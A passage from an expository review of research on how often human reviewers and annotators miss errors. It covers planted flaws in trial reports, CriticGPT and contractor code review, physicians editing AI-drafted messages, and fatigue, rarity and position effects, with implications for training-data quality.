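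Language models favour probable words, so their errors will often be words that a reader also finds probable, and annotators will probably find them hard to notice. "2015" fits the sentence about the tram line as well as "2014" does, and many readers would have assumed the claim about new customers without being told. None of these experiments used errors that a language model had made in prose, so applying their findings about students and reviewers to annotators is an inference, though a natural one.

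### Peer reviewers and flawed trials

Errors of method are harder for a reader to catch than errors of grammar, and the largest experiment on them used experts. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published reports of randomised trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. About 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, agreed to review the papers over several months. They knew that the papers were part of a study, and the journal didn't pay them.

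*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), by Schroter, Black and colleagues, reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Reviewers spent most of two hours on a paper, judging by the times in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a later meta-analysis, so haste doesn't explain these rates. The reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments, and did badly on errors about the context of the study.

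Reviewers may notice errors that they don't report. Greenhalgh, a professor who had reviewed for an experiment of this sort, objected in *Times Higher Education* that many reviewers would do as she did and "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline". Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper. If so, reviewers noticed more than 29% of the errors. But this can't fully explain the unreported errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they reported fewer errors than those who did. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

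The reviewers' overall verdicts were much better than their lists of errors. On the second paper, those without training found on average 2.13 of the nine major errors, yet 76% of them correctly recommended rejection. Finding two serious flaws is enough to justify rejecting a paper or to give the whole text a fair score, but under dense labelling the same reviewer would have approved the seven or so major errors they missed.

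The trial mainly tested whether training helps. After the first paper, a third of the reviewers attended a full-day workshop, a third received a self-taught package with exercises, and the rest got no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, against 2.13 for the untrained group. At best, training raised d from 24% to about 35%. On the third paper, about six months later, the figures were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer significant after adjustment for the reviewers' starting levels. Of the workshop participants who gave an opinion, 81% had expected their reviews to improve.

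The meta-analysis pooled this trial with three others, for a total of 616 reviewers, and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews, though results varied considerably between trials. These findings give developers little reason to expect that a day of instruction will raise detection. Longer training may work better. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews.

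Contradictions between numbers are even harder to notice. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published heart trial. The report already contained many pairs of contradictory statements, and the researchers planted no others. In one table, a measure of oxygen uptake goes from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the printed change is −29.3, which a reader has to do the subtraction to notice.

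Readers found 4.7% of the 39 discrepancies on average, and 62% found none. Half the readers were medical students, and the median time was only 20 minutes, but the median reader who was not a student also found none. When the researchers asked readers afterwards what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Many had instead been reading the results for their conclusions.

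### Contractors, planted bugs and CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied the reviewers most similar to real annotators. They were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' Python experience. They reviewed code written by ChatGPT and pointed out its problems. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about fifty minutes per review.

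Other contractors had first put bugs into the code. Each of them edited an answer from ChatGPT, described the new bug as though they had caught it in code review, and tested it on a model that writes critiques. The model was supposed to miss the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it caught the bug every time, the contractor had to write a trickier one.

An example in the paper replaces the Python line `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which makes n separate empty lists, with `[[]] * n`. The new line is shorter and its result prints the same, but it makes n references to a single list, so a change to one changes them all. Like "eats" for "eat", it is valid in itself and wrong only because the program needs separate lists.

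The researchers compared the contractors with ChatGPT and with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they had trained with RLHF to write critiques. Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique rated whether it identified the planted bug. Both models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, though the paper shows the human rate only as a bar on a chart, without a figure. Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on natural bugs that an earlier annotator had caught.

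McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why. They thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, followed by gaps in knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of some of the bugs. In the training data, the average human critique was 126 tokens long and the average model critique 310. A critic who makes more claims is more likely to find the bug, but also makes more trivial complaints and reports more bugs that don't exist. The human reviewers did both far less often. Their f and d were both low, even lower than the Danish students'. A developer can therefore usually trust the errors they mark, but will often be wrong to assume that unmarked code is correct.

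#### People and critics together

In another arm of the study, contractors received CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Raters preferred the resulting reviews to those of unaided people in about 60% of comparisons on natural bugs. These human-AI teams were more thorough than people alone but not more thorough than CriticGPT alone, though they reported fewer nonexistent problems than it did. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they mainly filtered out false alarms, and bugs that CriticGPT had missed probably stayed missed in most cases.

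In a separate test, contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early model made no significant difference.

#### Answers that annotators had called flawless

The researchers then ran CriticGPT on real training data. The model critiqued a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. Where the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second annotators rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

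The 24% is a share of the "flawless" answers that the critic had objected to, not of all of them. If the critic objected to half of the "flawless" answers (an invented figure), the answers with confirmed problems would make up 12% of the whole set, not counting any that the critic missed. Some confirmations may also be mistaken, since OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that annotators sometimes label wrongly after reading about a problem that the critic has made up.

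The low figure for a second reading is still worrying, because without the critic, a developer could have cited it as evidence that the first ratings were sound, when the two annotators may have missed the same errors.

CriticGPT itself learned to miss some kinds of error because of its training data. Compared with ChatGPT, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues observe that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Those types were rare because of which bugs the contractors chose to plant, not because of oversights in marking.

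The critic models of 2024 are out of date. In a later post, OpenAI says CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use, and presents a newer reviewer that can search a whole code repository and run the code. There is no similar reason to expect people's results to improve. OpenAI expected them to get worse, because a more accurate model makes subtler mistakes.

### Physicians with AI-drafted messages

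Unlike contractors, who know that they are there to find faults, people who use a model's drafts in their own work have other things to do. Biro and colleagues tested some of these users in a 2025 study for *npj Digital Medicine*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. In a simulation, twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

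One faulty draft had a typo in the name of a medicine. Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to stomach flu. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. On average, physicians let through two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one fixed all four.

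At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the typo, about as many as missed the medical errors. But with so few readers and only one error of each type, the study could easily have missed a real difference between them.

Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent a given faulty draft unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Misra and colleagues' scoring of user edits gives such a draft the best possible mark. Since 65% to 75% of physicians failed to fix the error, 20% to 40% must have edited the draft and left the error in. These cases are worse for a developer because an edited text looks as if someone has checked it. A rule like SALT, which raises the likelihood of the words an editor kept, would reinforce the vaccination advice in a message whose greeting the physician had improved.

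Ninety per cent of the physicians said they trusted the tool, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suspect that trust made them less careful, since most of the drafts were fine. But the simulation may exaggerate how much physicians leave unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes live trials in which clinicians made little use of such drafts and nearly always needed to edit them.

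### Errors of omission

Two of the four medical errors were largely omissions. Medical Economics reports that the reply about the sick child gave generic information about stomach viruses, and that five of the 20 physicians flagged what was missing. Much of that information may be true of stomach viruses, so a physician could check each sentence and find little to correct, even though the reply failed to tell the parent to get urgent help.

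Annotators can't mark an omission as a span of text, so dense labelling rewards every accurate sentence around it unless the developer scores missing information separately, as Wu and colleagues did. CriticGPT's format ties each comment to a quotation from the code, so a complaint about a missing safety check must be attached to a nearby line. Edits handle omissions better if the editor notices them. When a physician adds a missing warning, fine-tuning on the corrected text teaches the model to write it. If the physician misses the omission, the model trains on a fluent but incomplete reply, and a second reader who checks only whether each sentence is true will approve it again.

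Peer reviewers are also poor at spotting omissions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the details that reports of a set of randomised trials should have included but didn't.

A checklist prompts reviewers to check for omissions they might not notice unprompted. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior reviewers judged nine fixed aspects of reporting in each of 119 manuscripts, and the researchers could compare each of the 1,071 judgements with the verdict of two systematic reviewers. This method works only for omissions that someone foresaw. Trial reports have an agreed list of required contents, but there is no such list for a reply to a worried parent.

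### The rates side by side

The table lists surface errors first, then errors of substance, then omissions. Shafto's experiment isn't in it because her result is a difference between age groups.

| Error | Readers | Number of errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings, many with the right sound | 211 students (Søby and colleagues) | 20 | 33% |
| Wrong gender of article or adjective | The same students | 32 | 55% |
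| Wrong verb form | The same students | 32 | 59% |
| Wrong word order | The same students | 16 | 71% |
| Typo in the name of a medicine | 20 physicians (Biro and colleagues) | 1 | 25–35% |
| Contradictory or impossible figures (natural errors) | 260 readers of a trial report (Cole and colleagues) | 39 | 4.7% |
| Outdated vaccination advice | 20 physicians (Biro and colleagues) | 1 | 25–35% |
| Subtle bugs in code | OpenAI contractors (McAleese and colleagues) | At least one per answer | Well below both models |
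| Major errors of method | About 600 *BMJ* reviewers at the start (Schroter and colleagues) | 9 in each of three papers | 29%, 30%, 33% |
| Urgent signs of a blood clot overlooked | 20 physicians (Biro and colleagues) | 1 | 25–35% |
| Urgent signs of ketoacidosis overlooked | 20 physicians (Biro and colleagues) | 1 | 25% |
| Missing details in trial reports (natural errors) | Peer reviewers (*Four Proposals*) | A set of trials | About 20% |

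The rates don't fall steadily from top to bottom. The students hunting for bad grammar found misspellings about as often as physicians found a mistyped medicine or reviewers found a flawed method. Comparisons between rows are unreliable because the readers, the instructions and the time available all differ. Comparing errors within one experiment is safer, and the differences there can be large. In the heart trial, 18% of readers noticed the most visible discrepancy, and nobody noticed the least visible one.

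The lower half of the table supports a rough ceiling. On average, no group of readers caught much more than a third of the errors of substance, and these readers were mostly professionals working on material from their own field or close to it. A developer who assumes that annotators catch 90% of factual or logical errors needs some special reason to think so.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

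Researchers choose which errors to plant, and their choice affects how often people miss them. OpenAI's contractors kept the bugs that a model had trouble finding, which partly accounts for a low human score on them. McAleese and colleagues compared these with bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's output. Human critiques were thorough more often on the natural bugs, which were also less severe.

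That comparison is also biased, because the natural bugs were ones that an annotator had already caught, so they were bound to be fairly easy to catch. Neither set includes the natural bugs that annotators missed, which are the ones that end up as approved text. Both sets also consisted mostly of faults that a reviewer could point to in one place in a short piece of code. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs that spread over many lines.

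In other respects planted errors may be too easy to find. The Danish texts had an error about every fifteen words, and the *BMJ* papers were far worse than anything the journal would normally send out for review. Readers who keep finding mistakes have good reason to go on looking. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers found the original articles while searching the literature. A few of them concluded that papers already in print must be good, while others realised that someone had altered the text and looked harder. Unlike a user tidying up a draft, almost all the readers knew they were in an experiment, and most had been told to look for errors.

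Even with better design, researchers can't plant an error that they would not recognise themselves. The heart trial, whose errors were natural, shows what this leaves out. Cole and colleagues had analysed the report at length and knew of 37 discrepancies before they began, but their readers found two more. The researchers had also noticed that the report implied a negative score for one patient on a heart failure scale that has no negative values, which none of the 260 readers found. For that pool of readers, this error comes close to a persistent miss, and hiring another 260 people like them would probably not have revealed it.

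## Length, position, fatigue and rarity: when detection falls

An annotator who usually catches wrong dates will still miss some. Whether they catch one can depend on the length of the answer, where the date appears in it, how long they have been working, and how common errors are. A developer can control some of these conditions, such as the length of a shift, but others, such as the number of errors, change as the model improves.

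### Position and length

Programmers usually review software changes as an alphabetical list of files, and most start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether the order affects which bugs reviewers find. They asked 106 developers to review a change to five short files, with one bug in the first file and an unrelated bug in the last. For about half the developers, the two files swapped places. The researchers did not mention the bugs beforehand.

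One bug was a boundary error. The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. When this file came first, 34 of 56 developers (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other bug doubled the shipping charge for British customers because the code was missing a "break", the instruction that stops a program from running on into the next case. When this file came first, 26 of 50 developers (52%) found the bug, compared with 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

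Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the discount bug takes more effort to find, because a reviewer has to compare the documentation with the code. One developer who missed it said that "there was not anything obviously wrong with the code". A missing "break" is a familiar pattern that a reviewer can recognise without understanding the program. If this explanation is right, position should matter more for the unsupported causal claim in the tram summary than for a misspelling. But the experiment is too small to establish this, and judging by the counts, the gap between the two position effects could be due to chance.

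The developers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, which may explain most of the drop in detection. Over 70% of them denied that position had affected whether they found either bug, so asking annotators whether they read the end of an answer as carefully as the beginning would probably reveal little.

In real projects, too, people comment less on later files. Fregnan and colleagues found this in 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project), even after allowing for the number of lines changed. But fewer comments need not mean more missed bugs. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) therefore checked the files' later history, counting a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix, identified by words such as "fix" or "crash".

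By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The correlation with position was tiny (r = 0.022), and some of it may reflect the size of the pull request, since only a very large one has a thirtieth file. The measure is also loose, as it counts more than half of all files as buggy. The evidence that reviewers comment less on late files is much stronger than the evidence that those files end up with more bugs.

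Length has a clearer association with comments. In Rahman and colleagues' data, each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would lower them by about 60%. However, large pull requests may contain more trivial changes that need no comment, and the rate of hidden bugs did not rise steadily with size. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than twenty. The researchers suggest that a very small change gives reviewers too little context to judge it.

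A proofreading experiment provides some evidence on how length affects error detection in prose. Ahr (1959), in *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, had 216 students mark typing errors in fifteen pages about the geography of Canada. Averaged over groups who saw different numbers of errors, they caught 79% on pages 1 to 5 and 79% on pages 6 to 10. On the last five pages, the detection rate for each type of error was within about four percentage points of where it had started.

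Fifteen pages is longer than most answers an annotator has to read, so length alone may do little harm when the errors are misprints. The result is weaker evidence about a sentence that contradicts something ten pages earlier, because the students could catch "wark" for "work" without remembering earlier text. If such contradictions escape more often near the end of an answer, more late errors than early ones will become approved behaviour under Fine-Grained RLHF and plain fine-tuning. Training with Annotations would avoid part of the problem, since it ignores everything after the first marked error.

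### Time on task

In 1943, the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Ahr reports that they caught 84.3% of the double steps in the first half hour and 74.2%, 73.2% and 72.0% in the next three, so most of the drop came between the first and second half hours.

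Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on the watcher's performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Detection can fall for two reasons. Watchers may become worse at telling a double step from a single one, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or they may see as well as before but apply a stricter threshold, wanting stronger evidence before they report anything. A stricter threshold lowers both the detection rate, d, and the false-flag rate, f, while a loss of sensitivity lowers d without a matching fall in f. *Beyond detection rate* points out that the detection rate alone can't distinguish between the two causes.

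Klein and Feltmate find good evidence that the threshold becomes stricter during a session. Researchers dispute whether sensitivity also falls. In many experiments people already give almost no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate f can barely fall, and a stricter threshold can look like a loss of sensitivity.

The clock test is a poor model of annotation because a double step lasts only a moment, while an error in a text stays on the page. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when the signals stay visible. Many annotators can also set their own pace and take breaks, which Mackworth's watchers could not do.

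Doctors and other specialists who read mammograms work under conditions more like an annotator's. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 of them as they screened 1,069,566 women in England at their own pace. The share of cancers they caught did not change over 200 cases read without a break of twenty minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. They became faster, from 74 seconds per case to 55, and recalled fewer women for further tests, from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th case.

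In this programme, the growing reluctance reduced false alarms with no detectable fall in the number of cancers found. In Norway it may have led to some missed cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 610,104 women there in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first hundred cases and the number of cancers found fell by 5%. An annotator who grows reluctant to flag things will probably also drop mostly trivial complaints, but some of the doubtful claims left unmarked will be wrong.

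#### Paid annotators

The largest study of annotators found almost no fatigue. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. It compared each long-term worker's accuracy at the beginning and end of their time on a task, which could last months. Average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them. It rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers, the job most like marking errors.

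These figures could mask a drop in accuracy within one long sitting, as well as errors that most workers missed. Hata and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, so when most workers overlooked an error, overlooking it counted as correct. They checked 1,000 of the votes themselves and agreed with 98.2% of them, but the votes were on simple statements about pictures, which offer few opportunities to overlook an error.

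They also found that a worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 percentage points on average. Stricter acceptance rules did not make individual workers more careful, although some weaker workers left. The Danish students differed from one another far more than these workers typically changed over time. Choosing annotators well may therefore matter more than limiting their hours.

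Smaller studies of text annotation have mixed results. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, mostly in the later batches, where agreement between annotators also fell most steeply. They may have stopped reading closely, but the average run grew only from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, and a batch of more similar texts would also produce longer runs.

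*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes two annotators who labelled uses of a rhetorical device in research papers as annoying or not. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work. The other's rate on papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. This looks like a change of standard between sittings rather than fatigue, which would presumably have lowered the rate.

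*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) suggests that boredom and fatigue in the second half of a task partly explain differences between models trained on hate-speech labels, but the researchers had not tested this.

The order of texts can also affect labels, even when annotators aren't tired. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have. In the same way, a slightly doubtful claim could seem acceptable after a page of absurd ones. None of these annotation studies planted errors, so they measure how labels drift but not whether annotators miss more errors.

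### Rarity

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have since found it in trained radiologists, airport baggage screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

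*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The smallest studies found the largest shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

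Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

There is a serious reason to doubt that the effect is as strong in annotation. In many of the experiments, people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger with such feedback than without it. Annotators who mark errors in a model's answers seldom get this feedback.

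They also cite experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells in which the effect appeared only with feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite, stretching a category to include more things as examples of it became rarer. An annotator who now rarely sees a false claim might similarly start flagging clumsy phrasing, in which case f would rise and d might not fall.

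#### Rare errors in proofreading

Ahr tested the effect of error rarity in text. Six groups of 36 students read the same pages, with between 6 and 120 typing errors per five pages. The table covers the first ten pages, and its last two columns are calculated from Ahr's counts.

| Errors per five pages | Detection rate | False marks per student | Share of all marks that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
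| 6 | 70.8% | 5.0 | 37% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 3.7 | 22% |
| 15 | 78.4% | 3.4 | 13% |
| 30 | 86.1% | 6.4 | 11% |
| 60 | 85.3% | 4.8 | 5% |
| 120 | 79.3% | 5.2 | 3% |

Students whose text had 30 errors per five pages missed about 14% of them, while students whose text had six missed about 29%. The number of false marks did not depend on how many errors there were. If the students with few errors had missed more because they were more reluctant to mark anything, they should also have made fewer false marks, so they may have paid less attention instead. Because false marks stayed about as common while real errors became scarce, a mark in the cleanest text was much less likely to be right. Annotators checking a very accurate model could likewise miss a larger share of its errors and still "correct" sentences that were fine.

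The results from the last five pages weaken the case that scarcity itself makes errors harder to notice. On those pages, Ahr gave a third of each group 6 errors, a third 30 and a third 120, regardless of how many they had seen before. Detection was about 75%, 74% and 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. If scarcity itself made errors harder to notice, the students with 6 errors should have done clearly worse than those with 30. Perhaps the students still expected as many errors as on the earlier pages. Those who had seen more errors earlier did slightly better, but that difference wasn't significant either.

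Results from other checking tasks support the rarity effect. In a study cited by Ahr, people checking dial settings caught 80.6% of the wrong ones when 1.7% of all settings were wrong, and 95.3% when 21% were. In a radar experiment by Deese and Ormond, watchers detected 46% of targets when ten appeared per hour and 88% when forty did.

#### As models improve

A better model makes fewer errors. If rarity affects annotators as it affects people searching images, they will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if each one is as easy to see as before. If the number of errors halves, though, annotators will miss more in total only if their miss rate more than doubles.

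The experiments differ on whether people miss fewer errors in total when errors become rarer. In a thousand of Wolfe's images, 500 targets with a 7% miss rate give 35 misses, while 10 targets with a 30% miss rate give three. Ahr's students missed about four errors when five pages contained 30, and fewer than two when they contained six. In the radar experiment, though, watchers missed about five targets an hour whether targets were frequent or rare. Radar targets are brief, so the proofreading figures are probably the better guide. They suggest that a better model will leave fewer missed errors in its training data, but that annotators will correct a smaller share of the errors it still makes, which slows further improvement.

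The remaining errors may also be subtler, as OpenAI expects. A developer who sees the detection rate fall can't tell which cause is responsible. One way to separate the causes would be to plant the same errors in drafts from an older and a newer model. If annotators caught fewer of them in the newer model's drafts, the reason could not be that the errors were harder, but it could be that annotators trusted the better-written drafts more.

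In the simulation where physicians edited AI-drafted messages, four of the 18 drafts were faulty. If faulty drafts are much less common in daily work, physicians may catch an even smaller share of them.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only one increased detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The successful one was to insert short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback. Searchers then kept reporting targets more readily in the remaining images, though they also raised more false alarms. Annotators could similarly be given an occasional batch full of planted errors and then shown their results. Lightman and colleagues favoured solutions with wrong final answers, which also kept errors common and may have helped their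 workers stay alert.

### Several errors at once

Errors can also be harder to detect when they are close together. Radiologists know that a reader who finds one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss another, and psychologists call these misses subsequent search misses. The reader may feel that the job is done, keep looking for the same kind of abnormality, or still be thinking about the first one. Any of these could happen in the tram summary, where an annotator who has just fixed "recieved" may be thinking about spelling when they read the sentence with the unsupported causal claim.

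Signals may be easier to miss when they come soon after another. According to Ahr, watchers in Mackworth's data caught 74.1% of signals that came within a minute of the previous one and 79.6% of those that came after five to ten minutes. Ahr suggests that this could be why detection dropped again on the pages with 120 errors, about one every couple of lines, or that the students took longer over those pages and got tired.

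In the code-review experiment, the most relevant test, finding one bug did not interfere with finding another. Of the 52 developers who found the discount bug, 26 also found the missing "break" (50%). Of the 54 who missed the discount bug, 24 found the "break" (44%). Fregnan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which reviewers saw a comment that pointed out one bug. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the comment did not make reviewers overlook other kinds of bug.

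These results don't rule out that fixing an obvious slip makes people more likely to miss a subtler error next to it. The two bugs were at opposite ends of the change, with three files in between, so a reviewer had time to recover from finding one before reaching the other. Careful reviewers are also more likely to find both bugs, which could mask a moderate tendency for finding one to prevent finding the other. A better test would give everyone the same wrong causal claim and put a misspelling beside it for only half of them. Until someone runs that test, the effect is an inference from radiology.

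### Replicated effects and inferences

For a developer planning an annotation project, rarity is the most worrying of these factors, because errors become rarer as the model improves. Its effect on detection has strong support from laboratory studies, but the evidence from text is mixed. Time on task has been studied for even longer and is probably less of a threat to annotators who can stop when they like.

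| Effect | Support in its original setting | Evidence from people checking text |
|---|---|---|
| People miss more targets when targets are rare | Strong: 29 publications on visual search, though feedback enlarges the effect | One proofreading experiment, with a clear effect on the first ten pages and none on the last five |
| People miss more brief signals as time passes | Strong: 75 years of laboratory studies | No decline over fifteen pages of proofreading |
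| People raise fewer alarms late in a session | Two very large mammography studies | Small studies, with labels drifting in different ways |
| Reviewers comment less on late files | Strong: hundreds of thousands of pull requests | None |
| Reviewers miss more bugs in late files | Moderate: a clear effect for one of two planted bugs, and a very weak link with later bug fixes | None for errors of meaning |
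| Finding one error hides another | Long known in radiology, but no sign of it in code review | A small drop in detection on the most error-filled pages, with other possible causes |

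## Second readings of annotated data

Unlike researchers who plant errors, a developer with real annotations doesn't know what readers should have found, but can ask someone to read the annotated text again. The marks the second reader adds give a rough idea of how many errors the first reader caught, although errors that both readers missed stay hidden.

### Translators review marked translations

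In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google asked professional translators to mark errors in translated news and then to review marks on the same texts. Eight worked on Chinese-to-English translations and ten on English-to-German translations, nearly all of them produced by machines. The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for marking the span of each error, giving it a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and rating it major or minor.

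Three translators first marked each document separately. One then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also reviewed marks made by software. Reviewers could delete, change or add marks, and the researchers did not tell them whose marks they were seeing. The table gives the results as percentages of the existing marks.

| Whose marks | Translation into | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
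|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own | English | 10.9 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 30.1 |
| The reviewer's own | German | 10.2 | 6.4 | 83.4 | 41.0 |
| Another translator's | English | 25.3 | 12.8 | 61.9 | 59.2 |
| Another translator's | German | 20.9 | 11.7 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
| Software's | English | 28.7 | 23.3 | 48.0 | 173.8 |
| Software's | German | 24.9 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 202.1 |

Translators who reviewed their own annotations deleted about a tenth of their marks and added 30% or 41% more. They had already checked these texts once, presumably by the same standards, so most of the new marks were probably for errors they had overlooked. Riley and colleagues also conclude that finding missed errors is a primary benefit of a second pass.

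#### From added marks to a detection rate

Suppose a translator working into English makes 100 marks, then deletes 11 on review and adds 30. If the review is right, the text had at least 119 errors and the first pass caught 89 of them, or 75%. As a formula:

d ≤ (1 − deleted) / (1 − deleted + added)

The same calculation gives 69% for translators working into German. Reviews of another translator's marks imply lower first-pass rates, 56% for English and 59% for German.

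These figures are upper limits because the 119 excludes errors that both passes missed, and the real rate could be well below the limit. Suppose the first pass catches a share d of all errors and the second catches the same share of those left. The second pass then adds d × (1 − d) of the total, so the ratio of added to surviving marks is 1 − d. For translators reviewing their own work, this puts d at 66% for English and 54% for German. Even these figures may be too high, since leftover errors are presumably harder to spot than those caught first.

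Disagreement about what counts as an error pushes the estimate the other way. A reviewer may mark a phrase that the first translator noticed and accepted, which is not a missed error. Translators deleted 21% to 25% of a colleague's marks, at least twice the share they deleted of their own, so their standards differ. If a third translator deleted the newly added marks at the same rate, the limits from reviews of other people's work would rise from 56% and 59% to 63% and 65%.

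Translators reviewing their own work have fewer such disagreements, but they are more likely to miss the same error twice. Both kinds of review would fit a first pass that catches between half and three quarters of errors. Zhang and colleagues trained their translation models on professional translators' marks in the same two language pairs. If those translators caught errors at a similar rate, they left at least a quarter of them unmarked.

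Different translators' marks overlapped more after second passes, which is some evidence that the added marks were mostly real errors. The overlap between the characters two translators marked, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.31 and 0.35 for two first passes and between 0.36 and 0.39 for two reviewed sets. The translators compared had not reviewed each other's marks, so they had not copied them, though marking more text also raises the overlap slightly by chance. Agreement was still low, as it was among the annotators who highlighted spans for CH-Wang and colleagues.

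#### False marks

A reviewer might trust the existing marks too much. To test this, Riley and colleagues added false marks to one document in each language pair. Each false mark covered one or two tokens that none of the three translators had marked, and was given a random category and a "major" rating. To make the false marks less obvious, they mixed them with the marks of the translator who had marked the most errors.

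The researchers expected reviewers to keep almost none of the false marks. Reviewers working into English left 12.8% of them unchanged, and those working into German left 24.8%. A few reviewers account for much of the excess. The median reviewer kept 8.8% into English and 13.5% into German, but one reviewer kept 78.8%. A developer could use the same test to find reviewers who approve whatever they are given.

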